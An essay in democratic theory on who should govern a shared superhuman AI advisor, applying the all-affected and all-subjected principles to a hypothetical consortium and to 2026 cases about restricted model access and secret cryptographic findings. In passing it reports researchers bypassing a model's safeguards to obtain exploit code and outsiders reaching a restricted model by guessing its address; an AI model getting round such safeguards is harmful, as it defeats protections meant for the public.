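# Who should have a say in governing a shared superhuman AI advisor: the all-affected and all-subjected principles

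## The question, the advisor and the example used here

The all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle are rival answers to a question in democratic theory: who should have a say in a collective decision? Philosophers usually try them out on states, and on people at the edges of states, such as emigrants, foreign residents or those who live just across the border from a nuclear plant. The same question arises when several states set up a body together. Suppose that what they share is an artificial intelligence that answers questions better than any human can, and that its answers change life for nearly everyone, including the people of states that never joined. A third answer then has its supporters too, the one a shareholder would give: whoever pays decides. In one sentence each, the three tests are:

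- All-affected principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it.
- All-subjected principle: all and only those whom a decision binds or coerces should have a vote on it.
- Contribution principle: those who pay for an undertaking should govern it, usually in proportion to what they pay.

"Influence" is broader than "vote", since a hearing or a consultation can also count as influence. Theorists use "demos" to mean the people with a right to take part in a democratic decision.

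### An AI that only answers questions

The technical literature calls such a system an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned with safety, because a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future towards its goals, and those goals might be flawed. Restricting it to answering questions is one way to limit that power. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

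The advisor in this report is a superhuman oracle. The report assumes, generously, that its builders have solved the safety problem, so that its answers are honest and correct. A political problem remains, because although an answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it, the people who receive it have an advantage over everyone who does not. A state that obtains a design for a much cheaper battery, or a forecast of how its neighbour will bargain over a river, gains something at least as useful as money. Power therefore lies with whoever controls which questions the advisor is asked and who receives the answers.

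If a group of states (the consortium) jointly owns and runs the advisor, the consortium's governing body controls the advisor by deciding who may ask questions, what they may ask, what to release and which rules apply. The body also exercises power when it refuses a request. If it bars questions about a certain disease, patients in every country go without whatever the advisor would have found.

No such shared advisor exists. The consortium is a thought experiment, and so are its members.

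### Three members, two outsiders and one plan

Three states, A, B and C, form the consortium, and each has a vote in the governing body. D is a state outside the consortium, and E represents the rest of the world. The numbers are made up and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Status | Population (millions) | Share of cost | Effect of the cooling plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | member | 400 | 60% | slight gain |
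| B | member | 100 | 30% | slight gain |
| C | member | 500 | 10% | slight gain |
| D | non-member | 200 | none | weaker rains, poorer harvests |
| E | non-member | 7,000 | none | slight gain |

The members ask the advisor for a plan to cool the climate. Its plan would help everyone slightly except the people of D, because it would weaken the rains their harvests depend on. The three members together have 1,000 million of the world's 8,200 million people, or about one in eight. C has the most people but pays the least. On average, a person in B pays twice as much as a person in A and fifteen times as much as a person in C.

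*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) opens with a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. Some regions get a milder climate or escape the rising sea, and others get worse storms. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers, because American democracy gives outsiders no way to object. Fung and Gray point out that researchers are studying this kind of cooling and that a real scheme would also produce winners and losers. The consortium's case is harder because its members, unlike the billionaire, may have properly voted on their plan.

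### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

A democratic vote on whether D should have a vote would first require a decision about who takes part. If only A, B and C vote, they have assumed that D has no say over its own exclusion. Including D means somebody has already decided that D belongs and E does not. A vote on that decision would need its own electorate, and so on without end. This is the boundary problem. The political theorist Frederick Whelan gave the regress its best-known statement in 1983, calling it "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible" (quoted in Arrhenius 2004, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*). Whelan concluded that democracy has a limit here, and hoped that admitting this would moderate the grander claims people make for it.

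Arrhenius gives Northern Ireland as a real case of the problem. A referendum there, or in the whole United Kingdom, could have endorsed the existing border. An old-style Unionist would have accepted the result, but an Irish nationalist would have seen a kind of international gerrymandering, because the choice of electorate had fixed the outcome in advance. Both could be sincere democrats. The difficulty persists after a state is founded. In a collection from Bowman (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, Robert Goodin quotes Whelan's concession that earlier, undemocratic decisions about who belongs partly determine the results of even impeccable voting.

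Arrhenius uses an invented referendum to argue against simply accepting the membership that history has produced. The United States plans a nuclear test and can hold it in Nevada, where the fallout would reach only Americans, or beside the border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. American voters choose the border by a large majority. If existing states are the right electorates, this decision was flawlessly democratic, and even more democratic than choosing Nevada would have been. The cooling plan has the same structure, with D in Mexico's place, except that the members do not set out to move a harm from themselves to D.

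One of two replies to Whelan's regress is to begin with everybody. If all 8,200 million people take part in a founding vote on the consortium's charter, nobody can complain of being excluded. Arrhenius mentions this in a footnote as the obvious end of the regress. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, grants that a global demos would remove the puzzle but objects that citizens could not hold a global democracy to account. That objection applies to a standing world government, but much of it would not apply to a single vote on one institution's charter, in which the world's voters could even approve a governing body with three members.

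A founding vote has problems too. Somebody must draft the question and run the poll, including in countries without free elections. "Everybody" also needs a definition. It presumably excludes small children and certainly excludes the unborn, who would live longest with an altered climate.

The other reply is to test membership independently. Arrhenius asks why a prior vote should determine who is affected. Whether the plan weakens D's rains is a question of fact, and whether a lost harvest damages someone's interests is a question for a theory of interests, so neither depends on a vote. He draws a comparison with utilitarians, who hold that the right policy maximises well-being but have never thought that this principle should also settle what well-being is.

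Arrhenius bases this reply on his distinction between a normative ideal, which states the goal, and a decision method, which is a practical way of approaching it. Whelan had also objected that the all-affected principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that this is a fatal defect in a decision method, but not in an ideal, because people can use an ideal they will never fully realise to judge which of their actual procedures comes closer to it.

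Theuns objects that even if the whole world agreed on a test, officials would have to apply it and rule on the hard cases. Those rulings are political, so we would still have to ask who appointed the officials and who had a say in appointing them. On this view, the independent test only postpones the regress. Theuns is right that people have to apply any test, but Arrhenius's main point still stands. An election official who wrongly strikes a voter off the register has made a mistake, which is possible only because the right to vote does not depend on that official's ruling. In the same way, D could have a good claim to a say even if every panel that heard the claim rejected it.

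The objection is stronger when applied to evidence. The advisor is the best available forecaster of who would lose from the cooling plan, and the governing body decides whether anyone may ask it for that forecast. A, B and C would therefore control the evidence that D's claim rests on.

Theuns accepts that no demos can be founded democratically, but he denies that this is an obstacle to legitimacy. In practice, he argues, people who already lived under autocratic governments demanded the right to participate and eventually won it, and democracy is valuable as the remedy for that specific wrong. This argument is attractive for old states, but it helps less with a new body like the consortium, which has no autocratic predecessor to improve on and no settled population under its rule.

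### Who decides, over whom, and about what

The political theorist Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that most of the literature has focused narrowly on who belongs in the electorate, as this report has so far. He divides the problem into three variables. The constituency is the people with a right to take part in deciding. The domain is where, and to whom, the decisions apply. The scope is the range of issues the body may decide. For example, Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection inside the city but not about health services, and few people find this limit undemocratic.

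In Miller's ideal case, constituency, domain and scope match, so a group of people decides matters that are properly theirs for the area that they alone inhabit. The cooling plan falls far short of this, because its constituency is A, B and C, while its domain is the whole planet and its scope includes the world's weather. Miller's division shows that giving D a vote is only one possible repair. The members could instead narrow the domain by asking for measures whose effects stay inside their own borders, such as a sea wall instead of a change to the atmosphere. Or they could narrow the scope by ruling out questions about planetary engineering, leaving those to a wider body or to nobody.

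Miller cautions that adding an excluded group to the electorate may not change the result in its favour, though people who propose this tend to assume it will. If the group is a minority, the old majority may vote as before or even harden its position. Miller also doubts that every legitimate rule has to be made democratically, since states can create valuable international regulation by negotiating. D might therefore do better by negotiating a treaty with the consortium than by gaining a seat in it.

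Miller thinks the all-affected and all-subjected principles address only who belongs to the constituency. Anyone who applies them to the cooling plan has already accepted that the consortium may decide about the climate, and D could reasonably dispute that before asking for a vote.

### From joint guardians to Robert Dahl

The idea that being affected earns a say is much older than democratic theory. Writers usually trace it to a Latin maxim, *quod omnes tangit* ("what touches all"), from a law the emperor Justinian issued in 531. The law concerned wards (people under legal guardianship, such as minors) who had several guardians. According to Melissa Lane, in *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* (2024), the joint guardianship could end only if every guardian consented, because what touched them all in the same way needed the approval of all. Each guardian therefore had a veto.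 Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015), an essay on how lawyers have reused old texts, describes a weaker requirement, that a court summon every guardian first, which would give each of them only a hearing.

Medieval lawyers applied the maxim well beyond guardianship. In England it supported the view that all must consent to extraordinary taxes for the defence of the realm. It was also used to justify the power of representatives in early parliaments to bind the people they represented. The lawyers saw in the guardianship rule a more general principle of due process and thought it fair to apply it elsewhere. The Roman text did not concern parliaments, though, and Liberty Matters admits that a cynic could call the extension far-fetched.

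They also weakened it. Bracton, an authority on English common law, dropped both the phrase "in the same way" and the requirement that all approve, and asked only that everyone whom the matter touched be summoned. Lane explains that some such change was necessary because a case that could not proceed without the consent of someone overseas or in the Holy Land might never end. A consortium that needed the consent of everyone whom its advice touched would have the same problem on a far larger scale.

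Lane also points out that the "all" in the Roman cases was a closed list, which modern users of the maxim easily miss. The guardians held their office by earlier appointment, and in a related case the people with a right to be heard were the users of a particular aqueduct. The maxim gave force to rights that other laws had already created. No such list exists for the world's climate, so anyone who quotes "what touches all" on behalf of D still has to show which right of D's people is at stake. Lane thinks this is possible, and argues that people have a moral right to a fair share of the atmosphere and a moral right not to be unjustly harmed.

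The principle's modern history begins with *After the Revolution?* (1970), in which the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. Fung and Gray recount that doubts followed almost at once. Decisions about schools and decisions about zoning affect the same neighbours differently, so should some of them vote on one and not on the other? If influence should match how strongly a decision affects a person, should people who pay more tax have more influence? This last question comes close to the contribution principle, but it treats payment as one way of being affected, whereas a shareholder treats payment itself as grounds for a right to govern.

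Dahl also reported that a friend in Latin America had said, half-seriously, that his people should take part in American elections because the results had such profound consequences for his country. Dahl advised readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd. He also gave the rival all-subjected principle its standard wording, writing in 1989 that the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Under that wording, the friend has no vote if American law does not bind him at home, however much American policy harms his country. The people of D are in a similar position unless some rule of the consortium binds them.

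## List what the governing body decides and whom each decision reaches

Whether the consortium binds anyone in D depends on the decision. The governing body makes at least seven kinds of decisions about the advisor. These reach different groups of people, so each may call for a different demos. For example, someone with a strong claim to vote on switching the advisor off may have little claim to vote on its prices.

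In the table, a decision affects anyone whose life it makes better or worse, and it binds anyone whose actions it requires or forbids. Whether being affected or bound entitles someone to a vote is a separate question.

| Decision | People affected | People bound |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member | The applicant's people; existing members, whose votes then count for less; people in states left outside | The applicant, which takes on the duties in the charter |
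| Who may ask, and at what price | Askers; competitors who cannot ask or cannot pay; the customers and patients of both | Askers |
| Which questions to bar | Anyone whom an answer would have helped or endangered, in any country | Askers |
| Which answers to release or withhold | Anyone who could use the answer, and anyone against whom others could use it | Askers and staff who must keep a secret |
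| How to tell the advisor to behave | Everyone who relies on its answers, and everyone its plans touch | The staff who operate it |
| Rules for users and outsiders | Users, their rivals, and people whose details users type in | Users; outsiders too, if a rule names them and somebody can enforce it |
| When to switch it off | Everyone who depends on it or is at risk from it | Operators and users |

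The middle column nearly always includes people from D and E, while the right-hand column mostly includes only users and staff. Admission is special because the members it brings in then make all the other decisions.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already decides several of these matters for its customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that automatic filters screen requests to its model Fable 5 for anything that might help a cyberattack. The company deliberately set the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a stricter filter misses fewer dangerous ones. As a result, a programmer with an ordinary bug may get an answer from a weaker model. Customers must also let the company keep their data for 30 days, which helps it study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government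 directive to suspend access* (2026). This rule binds the customer, but it also affects people the customer writes about, such as a doctor's patients.

The governing body decides how to instruct the advisor, and in the cooling case that decision could matter more than any vote. If the advisor is told to find the best plan for A, B and C, it could honestly recommend the plan without mentioning D's rains, because nobody asked about them. If it also had a standing instruction to report serious harm to outsiders, the members would learn about the harm to D's harvests before they voted. This instruction would be almost no burden to the members, though they might find it awkward to have the warning on file.

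One decision can also have the same effect as another. A price that nobody in D can afford works like a ban on D's questions, and a long enough list of barred questions works like switching the advisor off for a whole field, such as medicine. If a charter gave non-members a vote only on outright bans, members could easily avoid that vote, for example by setting a high price.

### How an answer reaches people who never asked

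The advisor's answers most obviously affect other people when the asker acts on them. A, B and C carry out the cooling plan, for example, and D's harvests shrink. Many of these effects will be good. If a laboratory in B asks for a malaria vaccine and then makes it, children in E benefit even though nobody there asked for anything.

An answer can also hurt people even if nobody does anything to them. If firms in A learn to make batteries at half the cost, battery makers in D lose customers, even though their own factories work as well as before.

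When the advisor's answer is a warning, it matters who hears it first. Suppose the advisor tells A that a common type of dam will fail in a moderate earthquake, and A strengthens its own dams. Families living below the same type of dam in D are in no more danger than before, but they lack a warning they could act on. If a saboteur learns of the flaw before D does, the families are in more danger.

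People can also lose out when the governing body withholds an answer or, as with the barred disease, forbids anyone to ask for it. This loss is the hardest to complain about because a patient has no way of noticing a missing treatment, while farmers in D can see that the rains have weakened.

All of these effects appeared in 2026, in three cases involving models that private companies run. None of the models is a shared advisor, and they can write and run code as well as answer questions. The cases are still useful because in each, a few people controlled what a powerful model would do and for whom, and their decisions affected many others.

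### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That ability could help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations, about 50 at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

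Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Much of the benefit went to people outside the programme. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox, which made browsing safer for the browser's users. But The Next Web reported in the spring that more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so a small group knew of thousands of weaknesses in software that outsiders were also running.

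At that stage no government in the European Union had access. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued in April that all relevant institutions should have it "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, Germany's chief banking supervisor, urged the European Commission and governments to ask Anthropic or the United States to share the technology. A bank without the model could not find out which of its weaknesses the model would expose. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said the world could not protect the monetary system against massive cyber risks.

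Nagel's complaint about competition is separate from the fear of attack. A European bank could lose business to better-protected American banks without ever being hacked, and it could be hacked even if it had no American rivals. Reuters reported that Bank of America had belonged to the project from the start and that other American banks had since said they had access. Japan also gained access while Europe was still waiting, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*.

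Outsiders did get some information. In May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. A briefing could describe the general threat to banks, but it would not let any bank test its own systems. It also gave the regulators no say in who would get the model next.

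Tuhu Nugraha, of an Indonesian policy network, extended the complaint beyond Europe in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*. He argued that poorer countries get less warning and less time to prepare, and that they have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Free access alone would not answer that objection. A ministry with no engineers to repair what the model finds would still be badly placed, so Nugraha also asks for help with testing and preparation.

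Anthropic chose the partners, but the American government, which used the model itself, strongly influenced the choice. In late April the White House opposed a plan to widen access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The White House was reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without compromising the government's own access. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the company denied computing power was a constraint and said it was discussing additional parties with the government.

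On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, which each had to meet its security requirements before using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company had first worked with its existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. It picked organisations whose failure could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test gave great weight to the interests of outsiders but gave them no part in applying it. The people who could be affected had no way to argue that their own water company should come before somebody else's software supplier.

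There were good reasons to limit access to the model. Hobbyists had already got into it through an outside supplier by guessing its web address, and in June Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release. Giving access in April to every institution Nagel had in mind would have raised the risk of theft, including for the excluded countries. The better complaint is that one company and one government decided who got access, even where their choices were sensible.

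### The access order of June 2026

On 9 June, a week after announcing that expansion, Anthropic released two products built on a single newer model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before it could export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

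The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. People the order didn't name therefore lost access for a practical reason that had nothing to do with national security. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, but they lost its best answers.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. On that evidence, the order took a tool away from ordinary users while leaving attackers with other models that could find the same flaws. Some people nevertheless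 thought Anthropic had invited the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Access returned in stages, beginning with Americans. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users around the world regained access the next day. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 with the government for its other domestic and foreign partners.

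Users got the model back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic had also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two weeks of work had been about ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. A programmer in Nairobi who runs into the stricter filter is affected by a bargain between a company and a government, neither of which answers to Kenyan voters.

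The Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic could protest and negotiate. Amazon's research also had an influence, although the researchers had no formal role in the decision. One customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Most foreign users had no comparable way to challenge it. Americans could in principle hold their government to account at an election, but they had little information on which to judge it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out soon after the order that the government had not published its text, reasons or legal basis. The letter plainly bound Anthropic, but it is harder to say whether it also subjected foreign users to a rule.

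### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and passwords secret. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) explains that ordinary people depend on it for bank logins, private calls and home Wi-Fi. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the discovery changed only who knew about them, and nearly everyone who uses the internet has an interest in that.

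The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American networks, issued a statement with two other agencies. The agencies said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They called for upgrades with "the interests of the American people front of mind", although people in every country rely on the same mathematics.

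Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Britain, though a close ally that knew of the discovery, could not tell its own citizens more.

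Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which amounts to barring a class of questions. A published method would help attackers before defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems. A bank does not need these details to follow the official advice, which is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics.

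It might still need more information to decide how fast to move. The two companies have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, while Britain's cyber agency has kept its deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030. The companies and the agency know more than the public does, and an outsider cannot tell why they are moving at different speeds. Delay could also do harm. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A lawyer who sends a confidential file today would like to know whether its encryption is one of the weak kinds.

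Cryptographers who had not been told which algorithms were at risk tried to work it out from the NSA's guidance, and rumours circulated about one widely used standard. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A partly disclosed answer could therefore lose savers money before anyone had used it in an attack.

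Anthropic had been more open about a different discovery that same week. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newer standards, after sharing the work with outside cryptographers and the US government. Independent experts read it and judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Nobody could publicly check the withheld findings in this way. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

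The two companies and the US government thus decided what the world would learn. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part when a government decides to keep a vulnerability secret. He raises the possibility that the NSA had known about these weaknesses for years, though he doesn't claim to know. His reason applies whether or not it had, because a rushed replacement of the internet's cryptography would be expensive and disruptive for people far beyond the agencies. By the same reasoning, D's banks would have grounds to complain if the consortium's advisor found such a weakness and only A, B and C heard about it. But it would be difficult to consult the banks without giving the secret away.

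## Work out who is affected, and which effects earn a say

D's farmers, the European banks that could not use Mythos and the people whose old emails are protected by weak encryption can all complain that they had no part in a decision that affected them. Under the all-affected principle, being affected gives them a claim to influence the decision. How many people have such a claim depends on what "affected" means. For the cooling plan, some definitions include only the people of D, while others include everyone alive.

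### Why being affected might earn a say

*The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) gives two reasons for the principle. Decision-makers may neglect the interests of people who cannot influence them, and having some influence over whatever shapes one's life is part of being autonomous. The second reason can hold even when the first is weaker. If A, B and C were considerate enough never to harm D, D's people would have less need to protect their interests, but they would still live in a climate that others had chosen for them.

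Democracies usually deal with both concerns by giving citizens a vote on the laws of their own state. Fung rejects two arguments for limiting people's say to those laws. Binding law, backed by force, is not the only threat to people's freedom, Fung replies, because an employer's power over a worker can restrict choices just as much. Fung also doubts that good national laws can protect citizens from everyone else, because so many important decisions now come from foreign governments, multinational firms and private organisations. D is an extreme case, since no law its parliament passes can stop the rains from weakening. Fung admits that this second reply depends on facts about the modern world, and offers nothing to readers who think national laws still protect citizens well enough.

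*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren, 2024) argues from self-determination. People in different countries depend on one another for food, security and a stable climate, so they govern their own lives only if they have some say over those shared conditions. Warren points out that a democratic decision in one country can be tyranny for people in another.

*The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (Gould 2024) gives the principle a smaller role. For Gould, democracy rests mainly on shared activity, so people who pursue common goals in an institution should control it as equals. The all-affected principle then covers outsiders whom the institution's decisions reach. The citizens of A, B and C would have equal rights as members, while D's people would have a right to "democratic input". This might be a hearing, or full participation if D has more to lose than the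 members do. Gould also insists that decision-makers hear from outsiders directly rather than just imagine what they would want.

Good intentions don't guarantee any of this. Fung describes a study in which Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeljken asked the leaders of international charities whom they ought to answer to. The leaders named donors and board members, but also the people they helped, host governments, staff and the public. When asked whom they actually answered to, they said mainly donors and board members. The consortium could easily end up answering mainly to its funders too, since A pays 60 per cent of its costs and D pays nothing.

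*The Right to AI* (2025) makes a similar case about AI systems already in use. Because these systems influence who gets a loan or a university place, it concludes that citizens should be able to deliberate on the systems' objectives and use of data. Those citizens at least have a government that could regulate the systems, whereas D's government has no authority over the consortium.

### Goodin's argument for including everyone

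The political theorist Robert Goodin took the principle to its most expansive conclusion in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. He began with its most natural reading, which gives a vote to everyone whose interests a decision actually affects. As Fung quotes him, Goodin found this incoherent. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who votes, so nobody can know who was entitled to vote until the vote is over.

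The cooling plan shows how awkward this is. Suppose everyone in the member states votes, with 550 million people for the plan and 450 million against. If D has no vote, the plan passes and D's harvests shrink, which means D was entitled to a vote. If D's 200 million people can also vote, they all oppose the plan and defeat it by 650 million to 550 million. Their harvests are then safe, which means they had no right to vote.

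Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) explains this step with a choice between two options, each of which would change the situation of a different group. Both groups have an interest in the choice, whichever option wins. If the options are known before the vote, the electorate can be identified then too, which removes the circle. D can therefore vote on the cooling plan whether or not it goes ahead.

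But somebody has to choose the options. The members could consider a different method of cooling, building sea walls, or spending the money on hospitals. Lagerspetz points out that any dollar or hour used for one purpose could have gone to another, so nearly everyone in the world has an interest in some alternative. Goodin accepted the conclusion that we should ideally "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He agreed that this was impractical and asked which feasible arrangements would come closest to it. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) also argues that a perfect democracy could include any number of voters but still could not put some things to a vote.

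An advisor that can take any question makes the last step of the argument more convincing. A town council has limited powers and a limited budget, so a critic of Goodin can say that most of its possible decisions are too remote to count. The consortium's alternatives are much less remote. When the governing body asks for a better battery, it could instead have typed a request for a malaria vaccine or a crop that tolerates D's weaker rains. The advisor might also suggest options that nobody had put forward, so nobody could list in advance everyone the discussion might affect. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that decisions people never make can affect others significantly, and a question the governing body never thinks to ask is an example.

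Some of this depends on the advisor's capacity. If it can answer everybody at once, A's question about batteries takes nothing from a patient in E, but refusing to let the patient's doctor ask becomes harder to excuse. A charter could also close the agenda, for example by allowing only medical questions, but the people who write the charter have a completely open agenda. Goodin's argument therefore supports a worldwide vote on the charter much more strongly than a worldwide vote on each day's questions.

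Fung agrees that the "actually affected" reading cannot pick out a single correct electorate, but denies that this makes it incoherent. Two neighbouring towns might govern themselves separately for years without affecting each other. If the border moved by a few streets, each town would have slightly different voters and decisions, but either border could still include everyone affected. If one town then built power plants that sent toxins into the other, the people downwind would gain a claim to influence that town's decisions. Fung treats the principle as a guide for adjusting boundaries as effects change. Goodin has to include the whole world only because he wants a single electorate that will never need adjusting.

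That works well for harms that people can stop in time, such as those from the power plant, which the towns can shut. But the consortium cannot take back an answer it has published, and D might lose several harvests before anyone accepted its claim. Goodin is right to look at possible effects beforehand when decisions are both serious and hard to reverse.

### Versions that include fewer people

Most defenders of the principle want something narrower than Goodin's conclusion. Fung and Gray list six ways in which versions of it differ:

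- The organisations it covers. Dahl wrote about governments, while others include companies, charities and even individuals.
- The decisions it covers. Some theorists count only explicit decisions, and others include the agendas and resources that determine which options are available.
- The kind of influence it gives. Besides a vote, this could be a right to speak, membership of a union, or a legal duty on decision-makers to review their effects on outsiders.
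- How it divides influence, which could be equally or in proportion to the effect on each person.
- What counts as being affected, from any possible effect on any interest to serious effects on fundamental ones.
- How much weight it carries. It might be a tripwire that warns of a possible problem, a yardstick for judging institutions, or the foundation of democracy itself.

The consortium's founders could use the principle as a tripwire without giving any outsider a vote. They would simply agree to investigate whenever a decision seriously affected people who had no influence on it. Even then, they would need to know what "affected" meant. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest that being subject to a law is best treated as one way of being affected by it. Other definitions give these results for the cooling plan:

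| Who counts as affected | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the plan will probably affect | Yes | Yes |
| People whose vital interests it affects | Yes, if the lost harvests threaten their food or livelihood | No |
| People whom it harms | Yes | No |
| People whom the governing body affects regularly or deeply | Yes | Probably, over many decisions |
| People over whom the governing body has unchecked power | Yes, even if it rejects the plan | Yes |

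D qualifies on every line, or nearly so. The choice of definition matters far more for E, which has 35 times as many people.

Counting only probable effects can bring back Goodin's circle, because the probability that the plan will harm D depends on the probability that it passes, which depends on who votes. The founders can avoid this by asking what each option would probably do if the body chose it. The test also ignores unlikely disasters. If releasing an answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping somebody start a pandemic, it would probably affect nobody, yet everyone would have good reason to want a say.

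Gould and Warren count only effects on important interests. Gould would give people input whenever a decision seriously affects their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Warren counts effects on self-determination and on people's chances to develop their abilities, but not trivial ones such as missing a new film because of the crowds. Under either test, the business Joachim Nagel fears European banks would lose without Mythos would probably not entitle them to a say, while a risk that hackers would cut families off from their savings might entitle those families to one. D clearly qualifies if its people go hungry, but reasonable people will disagree about whether it does if its farmers lose a tenth of their income and everyone still eats.

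Lagerspetz thinks it obvious that only harm can create a right to take part. On that view E would have no say, because the plan helps its people. Bengtson (2020), in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that the usual reasons for the principle apply to benefits as well. A wealthy person has an interest in a tax cut and cannot protect that interest without a say in whether it passes. Benefits can also be paternalistic. If well-off people ban smoking for the good of the poor and treat what the poor want as only one consideration among several, the poor have not governed themselves, even if the ban improves their health. E's people could similarly object to a cooler climate they never requested. They would also lose the benefit if the members dropped the plan, so they have an interest in the result either way.

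Fung's version applies to organisations instead of single decisions. People should have influence over an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. A school board in Sacramento does not regularly affect people in Massachusetts, so they have no claim on it. Goodin (2024) argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that neighbours used to make sensible fellow voters because their dealings were frequent, wide-ranging, deep and fairly certain to happen. Where people now have such dealings with distant strangers, they have the same reason to vote together. One slight change in temperature would not meet Fung's standard for E. An advisor whose answers altered medicine, banking and farming every year probably would, so E might have a say over the consortium's general rules but not over this plan.

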